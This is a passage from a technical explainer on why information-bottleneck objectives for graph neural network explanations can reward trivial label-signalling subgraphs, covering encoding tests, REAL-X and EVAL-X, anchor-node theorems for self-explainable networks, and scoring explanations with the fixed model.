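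Trivial solutions remain optimal if a limit on information replaces the penalty. The explainer would then maximise I(G';Y) among all explanations with I(G;G') of at most r bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the best achievable value is the smaller of r and H(Y), and that trivial solutions reach it for every r. If r is below H(Y), one such solution copies the label with some probability and otherwise returns a constant. In the running example, a limit of 2 bits excludes the motif and allows the single edge. Once the limit reaches 4 bits, both are allowed and have the same I(G';Y).

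Changing the form of the penalty does not help either. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose replacing I(X;T) with its square, and Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, generalise this to a family of convex penalties. Both papers address a different problem, that varying β in the original objective does not produce the full range of compromises between compression and prediction. The new penalties do produce that range, but they still rise with the amount of information, and the single edge predicts as well as the motif with less information. Squaring raises the motif's penalty from 4 times the edge's to 16 times.

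These results concern the best possible solution, which training may fail to find. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore tested them on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They trained a neural network whose representation consisted of two numbers with added noise, and tried many values of β. Only three kinds of solution appeared:

- With β = 0, the representation predicted the digits almost perfectly but kept about 11.5 bits about the image, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.
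- With small positive values of β, the images of each digit collapsed into a compact cluster, so that the representation was in effect a copy of the label.
- With larger values, all the images collapsed into a single cluster.

The change from label copies to a single cluster came at β ≈ 0.45, although the theory predicts β = 1. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. Ordinary training can therefore find label copies, but the task here was easier than a graph explainer's, because a network can place its two numbers anywhere, while an explainer has to build its signal out of edges.

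A little noise in the labels does not change the picture much. Let ε be the total absolute difference between the true joint distribution of X and Y and one with the same inputs in which Y is a function of X. If 1% of labels depart from the function, ε is 0.02. For K classes and ε of at most ½, Kolchinsky and colleagues define

δ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log K

(they call it γ, which denotes the size limit here). They prove that, for any β strictly between 0 and 1, an optimal representation has at most H(Y) + δ/β bits of information about the input and at least H(Y) − δ/(1−β) bits about the label. They also show that, under any limit r on information about the input, some mixture of a label copy and a constant comes within δ bits of the best possible prediction.

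With two equally common classes, α = 2 (or β = 0.5) and 1% of labels wrong, δ is 0.44 bits, so an optimal explanation has at most 1.88 bits of information about the graph. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the maximum falls to 1.13 bits. The motif has 4 bits, well above both limits. The bound on prediction is much looser, and with 1% of labels wrong it guarantees only 0.12 bits of information about the label. But both bounds hold however the errors are distributed, even when they are concentrated in a few unusual graphs and no function h with label values is sufficient.

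## Evidence inside a subgraph and information in the choice of it

Edge a identifies the class without error, although every graph in the dataset contains it. This is possible because the explainer's output conveys both that the graph contains edge a, which is the content of the explanation, and that the explainer returned edge a rather than edge b, which is its selection. The content is true of every graph, so it carries 0 bits about the label, and the full bit comes from the selection. Mutual information includes both, so this edge scores as high as a house.

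### Splitting the information in two

For a subgraph g, P(y|g in G) is how common label y is among all graphs that contain g, whatever the explainer returns for them. P(y|G' = g) is how common it is among the graphs for which the explainer returns g. If the explainer only returns subgraphs that are really in the graph, the mutual information splits into two averages:

I(G';Y) = E[log₂ P(Y|g in G)/P(Y)] + E[log₂ P(Y|G' = g)/P(Y|g in G)].

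The first average is the contribution of content, and the second is the contribution of selection. When the explainer returns a house, the content raises the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 1, and the selection adds nothing. When it returns edge a, the content leaves the probability at 0.5 and the selection raises it to 1.

Many edges fall between these extremes. Suppose the graphs also had an edge c that occurs in 60% of the graphs with a house and 40% of those with a cycle. Finding c in a graph makes a house 60% likely, so c is a weak signal, and knowing whether it is present provides only about 0.03 bits about the label. But an explainer that has already classified the graph can return c only when the graph has a house, and anyone who knows this rule can then be certain of the class. For each such explanation, the presence of c provides log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits, and the explainer's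 choice to return it provides the other log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits.

Even the content's share is far above 0.03 bits. The 0.03 bits is an average that includes cycle graphs containing c, where the edge points to the wrong class. The explainer never returns c for those graphs. It returns c only where c points to the right class, which makes weak evidence look stronger.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this distinction precise. They treat the input as a list of features x, and an explanation as a pair: the positions v that the explainer selects and the values a at those positions. The indicator E_v is 1 if the explainer selects v for a given input and 0 otherwise. An explainer is encoding if, with probability above zero, it returns an explanation (v, a) for which

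Y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a.

For a graph, the features are the possible edges, and x_v = a means that G contains g. The condition then becomes P(Y|G' = g) ≠ P(Y|g in G), so an explainer is encoding exactly when the selection term above is positive.

Puli and colleagues prove that this dependence requires the explainer to sometimes, but not always, return g for graphs that contain it, and the label distribution to differ between the two cases. The table applies this test to several explainers. The probabilities are for the class that the explanation points to, or for either class if it points to neither.

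| Explainer | Probability from content alone | Probability once the selection is known | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the motif | 1 | 1 | No |
| Returns edge a for a house, b for a cycle | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Returns edge a for every graph | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Returns edge a or b depending on the motif's position | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Returns weak edge c, but only for houses | 0.6 | 1 | Yes |
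| Returns whichever bit the label copies (below) | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |

The motif explainer passes because it always returns a house at a given position if the graph has one there, so its selection is predictable from the content. The explainer that goes by position also passes, because although its choice varies, position is unrelated to class. Always returning edge a is not encoding either, so passing the test does not make an explanation useful. Passing does guarantee that any information about the label comes from the content, a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

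The last row is a borderline case of theirs in which the subgraph's content and its selection both contribute information. The input is three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x₃ = 1, the label copies x₁ with probability 0.9, and if x₃ = 0, it copies x₂ with the same probability. The explainer returns x₁ or x₂, whichever the label copies, and never x₃.

Suppose the explainer returns x₁ = 1. Since the label depends on x₁ only half the time, the probability of Y = 1 given this value alone is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. But the choice of x₁ reveals that x₃ = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. In total, the explanation carries 0.53 bits about the label, of which 0.36 come from content and 0.17 from selection. The explainer omits x₃, the bit that made x₁ relevant. If it also returned x₃, it would no longer be encoding, because the value of x₃ would account for the choice.

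### Selectors and predictors trained together

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already shown how training can produce such codes. They studied L2X and INVASE, two methods in which one network, the selector, picks features of an input, and a second, the predictor, predicts the label from them. INVASE trains the two together to maximise

E[log q(y|selected features) − λ × (number of selected features)],

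where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label. L2X sets a limit on the number of features instead of penalising it.

Unlike GIB, neither method penalises information about the input, but a penalty on extra features is enough to create the signal problem. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector for a penalised objective picks at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and then picks a feature whose position stands for the class, while the predictor learns to read the class from that position. Showing the actual evidence would usually take more features and so increase the penalty.

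If the input does not determine the label, the selector can signal probabilities in the same way. A 784-pixel image allows 785 different messages with at most one selected pixel, and 307,721 with at most two.

Joint training can also hide features that, like x₃ above, matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the medical example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Which image the predictor receives indicates the troponin result, so the selector can omit troponin and select one fewer feature.

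### Training the predictor on random subsets

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, prevents the selector from passing the label to the predictor through its choice of features. During training, a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each feature of an input, and the predictor has to predict the label from the features that remain. The choice of features therefore carries no information about the label, and the predictor can learn only from their values. Ideally, it learns P(Y|x_v = a), the probability of the label given the content alone. The selector then learns to pick features that help this predictor, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices.

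EVAL-X scores any method's selections with a predictor trained in the same way. The predictor's average log-probability for the correct label equals the content term in the split above, up to a constant. EVAL-X gives no credit for edge a.

Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on the MNIST digits. They also built BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor together. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model using the whole image.

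| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its own predictor identified the digit from that pixel 96% of the time, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most informative, because they differ mainly in how they train the predictor.

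The gap for INVASE is harder to interpret. INVASE picked much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could convey little about which digit was shown. The gap may instead arise because EVAL-X predicts less accurately from those pixels than a predictor that specialises in them. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on synthetic data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X underestimated performance by at most 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating this check for every subset of 784 pixels would be infeasible.

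On the same synthetic data, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X selected that feature for every input, while the jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X (up to 11% of its selections, compared with at most 3% of theirs).

The last test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52–54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions, though a radiologist cannot tell from an image which regions the predictor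 relied on.

### Encoding that a content-only reader misses

An explainer can still encode when the predictor reads only content. Puli and colleagues prove that an explainer with the highest possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding, but reaching that score may take more features than a size limit allows. In the three-bit example, an explainer limited to one bit scores highest by returning whichever bit the label copies, which is encoding. Always returning x₃ would avoid encoding, but x₃ alone carries no information about the label.

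The same thing happened when they trained REAL-X itself to select a single feature. On simulated data of this kind, it matched the encoding explainer on at least 80% of inputs. On images where a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, it matched the encoding explainer every time, selecting the relevant animal and never the colour.

An explainer can also mislead a content-only reader with many weak signals. Suppose a graph with a house contains ten edges like c, which occur independently within each class. Each multiplies the odds of a house by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together they bring the odds to about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. An explainer with access to the class can return these ten edges and leave out every edge that favours a cycle. A graph with a cycle could contain the same ten edges, but the explainer would return different edges for that graph.

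*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) similarly built explanations for movie reviews from words statistically associated with the label a model had predicted, using nothing else about the model. With 10 to 100 words per review, EVAL-X did not flag these explanations as encoding because they scored too well.

Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty to EVAL-X. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts α times the average of I(E_v;Y|x_v = a), the information that the selection adds to the content. For any encoding explainer and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the encoding one lower. This standard is severe, because with such an α an explainer that always returned an irrelevant feature would outrank the borderline explainer above, which provides 0.36 bits of real evidence. Measuring the information from content and selection separately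 is more useful for comparing explanations than a single ranking.

Encoding can also arise without a predictor trained on the selections. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and to list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the correct adjective but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

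### The same failure in text

Text-classification researchers had described the signal problem earlier. In their work, a generator picks a few words as the "rationale" for a label, and a predictor classifies the text from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls the problem "degeneration" and gives two examples. The generator could return the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, or the two networks could learn to use full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones.

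The proposed remedy is a third network that predicts the label from the words left out of the rationale, while the generator is trained to make those predictions inaccurate. If the rationale is only a signal, the real evidence is still among the remaining words, and the third network can use it. Similarly, removing edge a from a graph leaves the house intact. But the remedy does not detect every encoding. In the three-bit example, the two bits left over carry no information about the label, so the third network could do no better than chance.

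Azzolin and colleagues have since reproduced the punctuation code in graph form. They deliberately trained self-explainable networks to return a comma or a full stop as the explanation for a sentence's sentiment, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025) address a different problem in their work on graph rationales, *Learning from shortcut*. They try to stop networks from relying on backgrounds that happen to accompany a motif in the training data, such as a wheel-shaped base that usually comes with a house. Such a base is misleading evidence, but its presence does predict the label in training, so the problem lies in what the subgraph contains rather than in how it is selected.

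### Different reasons for different classes

A house and a cycle are different reasons for different predictions, so any good explainer will return different subgraphs for the two classes. A correlation between selection and label therefore does not by itself prove encoding. By definition, encoding also requires the selection to be informative to someone who already knows that the graph contains the subgraph. The motif explainer's selection is perfectly correlated with the label, but it adds no information once we know that the graph contains the house.

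Choosing reasons to suit a class can mislead even when each reason is genuine. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) imagine a patient whose chance of readmission, given the hospital discharge note, is 55%. The note says the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation of why the patient might be readmitted could omit "denies", and the remaining words would suggest a chance of 80%.

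They prove that, if an explainer is given the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better on average than the whole input does. An explainer that is given only the predicted label cannot do this on average, but it can still make the prediction look too certain for individual inputs. They recommend choosing features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values for the whole input. PGExplainer's loss makes this kind of comparison, but GNNExplainer's does not, which is why GNNExplainer favoured the overconfident subgraph C.

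The objection is most convincing when a class has no distinguishing feature of its own. Non-mutagenic molecules in the larger mutagenicity dataset, for example, stand out largely by lacking NO₂ and NH₂ groups. A subgraph contains only edges that exist, so it cannot display a missing group. In the setting of Puli and colleagues, by contrast, an explainer could select the positions where a group might have been and show that they are empty. Carbon rings occur in both classes, so if the explainer returns one for these molecules, only the selection reveals the label. Returning nothing has the same effect. An explainer for such a class can avoid encoding only by returning enough of the molecule to rule the groups out, which may be nearly all of it.

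## When a real subgraph can carry the label

Huang and colleagues define an explanation as a masked copy of the input graph, but the proof of Theorem 1 allows explanations that are not part of that graph. An explainer that masks edges can only keep edges the graph already has. If explanations must be real subgraphs, pure label signals are optimal for some tasks and unavailable for others.

### Subgraphs shared by a whole class

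To reveal only the graph's label, the explainer must return each subgraph it uses for a class equally often for every graph in that class, so all those graphs must contain it. It must also return different subgraphs for different classes. A task therefore allows a pure signal exactly when each class can have its own subgraph that occurs in every graph of that class. Edges a and b meet this condition because both occur in every graph of both classes.

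Suppose instead that each graph consists only of a house or a cycle, at one of eight positions that share no edges. No edge then occurs in every graph of a class, so the only explanation that contains no information beyond the label is the empty subgraph. With α = 10, its total under GIB is 10 bits, while the motif's is 4, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 fails for this task. The motif isn't optimal either, because an explainer that returns the cycle for a cycle and nothing for a house also identifies every label, with a total of 2.5 bits.

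Graph symmetry is another obstacle. A text explainer can return the first word for one class and the last word for the other, but the nodes of a graph have no order. Message passing ignores order, so a graph neural network computes identical numbers for nodes with identical features and surroundings. For example, it cannot pick out one of three hydrogen atoms attached to the same carbon. The reader has the same limitation, so it can tell edges a and b apart only because their end nodes have different features. If all nodes had the same features, the explainer would have to use shape or size, such as a single edge for a house and a path of two edges for a cycle.

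Finally, the score of the signalling edge has to depend on the label. This is easy if the motif is close to that edge. If it is far away, a network with few layers may give the edge the same score in every graph, and so may explainers such as PGExplainer, which score each edge from its neighbourhood alone.

### One anchor node for each class

Azzolin and colleagues proved that real subgraphs can meet these conditions in self-explainable networks. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. Their theorem assumes that the graph determines the label and that the extractor gives each node either the maximum score of 1 or a fixed baseline score. If an anchor set exists, a network can reach the lowest possible average loss when its extractor returns the anchor node for the graph's class and its classifier maps that node to the label. The theorem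 covers five methods, including GSAT and SMGNN, which penalises the sum of the node scores.

One example uses graphs of red and blue nodes linked at random. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, both without edges. The extractor can compare the number of red and blue nodes, then return the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to tell green from violet. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives another perfect network, so the same node can explain opposite predictions in two equally good models.

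With ordinary message passing, an isolated green node would receive no messages and get the same score in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks in which every layer also adds a sum over all nodes to each node's update, so the green node's score can depend on the colour counts. Their theorem guarantees only that a suitable extractor exists as a mathematical function, which a particular architecture may be unable to compute.

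In the proof for GSAT, the loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times GSAT's penalty, summed here over nodes instead of edges. A node with the baseline score r adds nothing to the penalty, and a node with a score of 1 adds log(1/r).

1. The extractor gives one anchor node a score of 1 and every other node a score of r, so the weighted penalty is λ log(1/r).
2. The classifier compares the scores of the anchor nodes and always predicts the correct label, so the cross-entropy is zero.
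3. Azzolin and colleagues assume that an explanation cannot be empty. At least one node must then have a score of 1, so no other explanation can have a lower loss.

The zero cross-entropy does not quite match GSAT's training, where the classifier receives a randomly thinned graph instead of the scores themselves. With r = 0.7, the anchor node for the wrong class survives 70% of the time, and when it does, the anchor nodes do not indicate the class. A classifier that used only these two nodes would have a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits. The other nodes also survive 70% of the time, so the classifier could count the remaining red and blue ones instead. The argument fits SMGNN better because its baseline is 0 and unselected nodes disappear completely.

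Another of the five methods, CAL, trains a second classifier on the part of the graph outside the explanation and pushes it to give every class the same probability. The anchor nodes remain optimal, even though they leave all the red and blue nodes outside the explanation, because the second classifier can meet this requirement by ignoring its input.

### Signals smaller than the motif

Few real datasets have a node that occurs in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues also prove a more general version. They assume that each class has its own collection of subgraphs, that no subgraph belongs to two collections, and that every graph contains at least one subgraph from the collection for its class. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true motif of its class, a network that returns the smallest one available has a loss no higher than a network that returns the motif. This holds even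 if the subgraphs provide no evidence about the label.

In the house-and-cycle graphs, suppose edge a comes in four versions and edge b in another four. Each graph contains one version of each, chosen at random regardless of class. An explainer can return whichever version of a is present for a house, and whichever version of b is present for a cycle. The returned edge is no longer a pure signal, because it also reveals the version, which carries 2 bits of information. GIB's total is 3 bits, still below the motif's 4. With sixteen versions of each edge, the total would be 5 bits, and the motif would score better under GIB.

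A dataset with a varied background can rule out label signals under GIB, but not under the loss that GSAT actually minimises, however much the background varies. If unselected edges stay at the baseline of 0.7, GSAT's penalty depends only on how many edges the extractor selects, unlike GIB's compression term. Before weighting, the penalty is about 3.1 bits for the house's six edges, 2.6 bits for the cycle's five and 0.5 bits for any single edge.

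### What trained networks highlighted

These theorems describe optimal solutions, and training may find others. Azzolin and colleagues trained three methods with their usual losses, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. The third method, DIR, falls outside the theorems. It keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes, which the researchers reduced from 50% to 1% on the red-and-blue graphs and from 60% to 10% on the texts.

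The experiments used four datasets. MNISTsp turns MNIST digits into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. The molecules come from the larger mutagenicity dataset. In the sentiment dataset, each word is a node, and every text also has exactly one comma and one full stop, as isolated nodes with fixed features. The accuracies below are averages over several training runs, while the descriptions come mostly from individual runs.

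| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100% | About one red node (negative) or one blue node (positive) |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | The violet node (negative), usually one blue node (positive) |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | The green and violet nodes (negative), nothing (positive) |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background |
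| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background patches |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | Individual atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | Individual atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole text |
| Sentiment | DIR | 82.5% | The comma and full stop (negative), often stop words (positive) |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |

DIR also failed to learn two of the tasks, with an accuracy of 20% on MNISTsp and 54% on the molecules.

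DIR's other two results are the clearest evidence that signalling can arise unintentionally. On the red-and-blue graphs, its explanations contained about one node. A single node cannot show which colour is more common, so nearly all the information about the label must have come from which node the extractor chose or the score it gave that node. The comma and full stop are equally uninformative, since every text contains both and their features never change. The stop words are weaker evidence because their features come from a language model that processed the whole text, so a word like "and" may carry some of the text's sentiment.

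On the red-and-blue graphs, SMGNN encoded the label in an even simpler way than with an anchor set, by selecting nothing at all for positive graphs. The theorem assumes that explanations are never empty, but training did not prevent empty ones. SMGNN's background patches on MNISTsp are harder to interpret. Its scores there were sometimes so low that no node passed the cutoff of 0.5, and Azzolin and colleagues rescaled them before deciding which nodes to count as the explanation. The classifier used the original scores, so some information about the digit may still have reached it through small weights. In that case the explanation would still mislead a user, but the choice of background patches would not have to encode the label.

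GSAT did best on MNISTsp, where it ranked a node from the digit above a background node 82.5% of the time, compared with 43% for SMGNN. Its loss did not force it to avoid a label signal, and Azzolin and colleagues attribute such successes to how training happens to go. They also planted irrelevant explanations on the other three datasets, as they had with the punctuation code, again with little loss of accuracy.

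Earlier experiments by Miao and colleagues also gave mixed results. GSAT ranked a motif edge above an edge outside the motif 98.7% of the time on BA-2motifs and 99.6% of the time on the mutagenic molecules. This may still be consistent with the individual atoms in the table, because an extractor can rank the right edges first even when most of them fall below a cutoff. Yu and colleagues' method, which also uses GIB, classified 93.1% of MNISTsp graphs correctly but ranked the edges no better than chance (51%). On BA-2motifs, its ranking score averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 28 points over ten runs. Since no score can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means some runs ranked the edges very badly, even though every run used the same objective and data.

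Pressure towards small explanations does not always produce a signal. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SMGNN on BA-2motifs with increasingly strong size penalties. They ran each network a second time on its own explanation and compared the edge scores. With weak penalties, motif edges kept their scores and accuracy was around 95–97%. With the strongest penalty, the scores of motif edges shifted along with those of neighbouring edges, and accuracy fell to 81%. A label signal would have allowed a tiny explanation with no loss of accuracy, so training evidently did not find one. This may be partly because all nodes in BA-2motifs have the same features, which leaves few ways to build a signal.

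### A theorem in favour of the true subgraph

Miao and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to point the other way. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph S that determines the label, so that

Y = k(S) + ε,

where k is an invertible function and ε is noise independent of the graph. They conclude that, for any β from 0 to 1, choosing G' = S maximises I(G';Y) − βI(G';G), which is GIB with β in the place of 1/α. They take this as a guarantee that GSAT can remove spurious correlations by extracting only S.

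The proof rewrites the objective as

(1−β) I(G;Y) − [(1−β) I(G;Y|G') + β I(G;G'|Y)].

The first term does not depend on the explanation, and neither term in the brackets can be negative, so any explanation that makes both zero is optimal. I(G;Y|G') is the information the graph adds about the label once the explanation is known. It is zero for S, because S contains everything relevant to the label. I(G;G'|Y) is the information the explanation carries about the graph beyond what the label gives. Miao and colleagues argue that it is also zero for S, because k is invertible and so the label determines S.

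An explainer that returns edge a for a house and edge b for a cycle also makes both terms zero. The theorem is therefore consistent with the results on label signals. It proves that the true subgraph is an optimum, but the guarantee would require it to be the only one. For β strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem excludes some bad explanations. If a wheel-shaped base accompanies the house in 90% of graphs, an explainer that always returns the base leaves some uncertainty about the label, so it cannot be optimal. But an explainer that detects the motif and then signals the class with an irrelevant edge can still be optimal.

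When the true subgraph and a smaller signal score equally under GIB, GSAT's loss can be lower for the signal because its penalty grows with the number of selected edges. The more general theorem of Azzolin and colleagues also applies.

The invertibility assumption is also very strong, because it requires each label to correspond to exactly one subgraph. The house-and-cycle graphs violate it because the label does not determine the motif's position. For these graphs, the second term in the brackets equals the 3 bits of position, and the motif is not optimal. The assumption holds only if the explanation records just the motif's shape.

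Several of GSAT's own benchmarks violate the assumption even for shapes. A mutagenic molecule may have an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group, and people draw the digit 7 in many ways. The theorem therefore can't explain GSAT's good results on these datasets. Spurious-Motif fits the assumption better, since each of its classes has a single motif. But on that dataset, GSAT with its standard backbone ranked a motif edge above a non-motif edge only 72–78% of the time. Cai and colleagues raised this to 80–84% by feeding the network's edge scores back into it and fine-tuning it on the result.

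The theorem also requires S to determine the label exactly. If the noise ε can change the label, knowing the label no longer reveals S with certainty, and the argument for the second term fails. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, one fixed subgraph for each, and 10% of labels flipped at random. With β = 0.6, the true subgraph scores 0.53 − 0.6 = −0.07 bits, less than the 0 bits for an empty subgraph.

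### The smallest subgraph with the right label

An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), uses "trivial explanation" differently, to mean a smallest subgraph for which the model makes the same prediction as for the whole graph. The paper assumes that the classifier gives the correct label for any graph it receives, including a small subgraph, and that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing. Under these assumptions, a perfectly accurate network minimizes the losses of GSAT and several similar methods exactly when its extractor returns these smallest subgraphs.

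Both papers use the same GSAT loss but make different assumptions about the classifier. In the 2026 theorem, the classifier can learn any mapping from subgraphs to labels, whereas in the 2025 theorem it must apply the true rule to the subgraph it receives. In the red-and-blue example, a lone violet node therefore can't stand for "positive" under the 2025 theorem, because a graph with no blue nodes is negative.

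Even so, these explanations can omit most of what matters. Azzolin and colleagues compare the rules "the graph has at least one edge" and "every node has an edge". If a graph satisfies both, any single edge is a smallest explanation under either rule, so a user could not tell which one the model follows. A graph with two linked nodes and one isolated node fails the second rule because of the isolated node. But each of the three nodes would also fail it when taken alone, so an explanation that shows one of the linked nodes is as small as one that shows the isolated node.

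The problem is less serious when the label depends on the presence of a motif. For rules of the form "the graph contains X", Azzolin and colleagues prove that a smallest explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant, meaning a minimal subgraph that guarantees the prediction no matter how much of the rest of the graph is added back. If an NO₂ group makes a molecule mutagenic, the group alone is such an explanation. This explanation can still omit other sufficient reasons. For example, the molecule may also have an NH₂ group that would keep it mutagenic without the NO₂. The result does not cover negative graphs, whose label depends on the absence of the motif.

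Counting tasks have no such guarantee. In a graph with 50 blue nodes and 40 red ones, a prime implicant needs 41 blue nodes, because with fewer, adding back all the red nodes would change the label. The smallest explanation is a single blue node, because a subgraph containing only that node has more blue nodes than red. GSAT found almost exactly this solution in the experiments above. The classifier can label the node correctly without an arbitrary code, but nearly every graph contains a blue node, so its presence is very weak evidence about the class. Most of the information still comes from the extractor's decision to return a blue node instead of a red one. This is encoding in the sense of Puli and colleagues, even though applying the true rule to the blue node gives the correct label.

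## Scoring the subgraph with the model being explained

A label code only works if the reader knows it. The ideal decoder knows every code, and a classifier trained alongside the extractor can learn one, which is how Azzolin and colleagues could prove that such codes reach the lowest possible loss. The model f has fixed weights, so it learns nothing from the explainer's choices. Huang and colleagues therefore put f in the place of the ideal decoder. Their modified GIB is

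minimise I(G;G') + α CE(Y, f(G')), subject to E|G'| ≤ γ,

where CE(Y, f(G')) is the average cross-entropy between the label and f's prediction when f receives only the explanation subgraph. They argue that the original objective measures how well Y can be predicted from G' by any means at all, without relating that prediction to the model.

### The cost of a signal that f cannot read

With f as the reader, the earlier formula for a reader's cross-entropy becomes

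CE(Y, f(G')) = H(Y|G') + E[KL(P(Y|G') ‖ f(G'))].

The modified objective therefore equals the original plus α times the divergence between f and the ideal decoder. A signal that f cannot decode has H(Y|G') = 0 but a large divergence.

In the house-and-cycle example, suppose f gives each class a probability of 0.5 when it receives a single edge or an empty graph. When it receives a motif alone, it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.966, so the cross-entropy is 0.05 bits. With α = 5, the totals in bits are as follows.

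| Explanation | Information about the graph | Uncertainty left about the label | f's divergence from the ideal decoder | Original GIB | Modified GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a or edge b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Empty subgraph | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Motif | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.25 |

The single edge goes from best to worst. It can't be optimal at any α, because f predicts no better from it than from the empty subgraph, yet it carries 1 bit about the graph. The motif has the lowest total of the three only if α is above about 4.2, and below that the empty subgraph has the lowest. The whole graph also carries 4 bits, and f may be slightly more confident on it than on the motif, so the size limit has to exclude it.

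The result depends on f predicting the class much better from the motif than from a trivial subgraph, and real models may not do so. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) measured a model's average uncertainty on BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset where a node's class depends on its place in a house. For nodes at the top of the house, the entropy of the model's output was 1.21 when it received the house and 1.25 when it received only the node itself. For nodes at the bottom, the gap was wider (0.95 against 1.24). These figures measure confidence, not accuracy, but a gap of 0.04 would give the modified objective little basis for favoring the house over the single node. They also found that the model often predicted the right class from parts of the house, such as its square or its triangle, with similarly low entropy, so an objective that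 scores subgraphs with this model would not strongly favor the full house over those parts.

Small subgraphs also differ from the graphs f was trained on, which can make f misread good explanations as well as bad ones.

### An old loss with a new reason

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already scored subgraphs with the cross-entropy of f's prediction. Luo and colleagues adopted this loss for PGExplainer "considering efficient optimization". In 2023, Zhang, Luo and Wei still described it in *MixupExplainer* as a widely adopted approximation to the intractable H(Y|G'). Luo is also an author of the paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced the modified GIB. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier methods used this loss and say they add the rationale for it.

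Under the new rationale, f's divergence from the ideal decoder is necessary, because it is the only part of the cross-entropy that counts against edge a. If the cross-entropy is instead an approximation to H(Y|G'), as in the old rationale, this divergence is an error to reduce. Eliminating it would bring the signal problem back.

Some papers treat the two quantities as interchangeable. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) uses the same decomposition to conclude that maximising mutual information with the label "is equivalent to" minimising cross-entropy. The equivalence is reasonable for a reader trained until its divergence is close to zero, but it is false for a fixed f, because changing the explanation also changes the divergence.

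The protection also covers only the input that f scored. GNNExplainer optimises a graph with weakened edges and then shows the user the edges with the highest weights, so f may never have scored the subgraph that the user sees. Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the model on these final subgraphs for BA-Shapes. Its prediction differed from the original for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's. It differed in 66% of cases for nodes at the top of the house when GNNExplainer's explanations were cut to six edges. They recommend checking the final subgraph and trying the next-best explanation if the prediction has changed.

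### What the compression term still rewards

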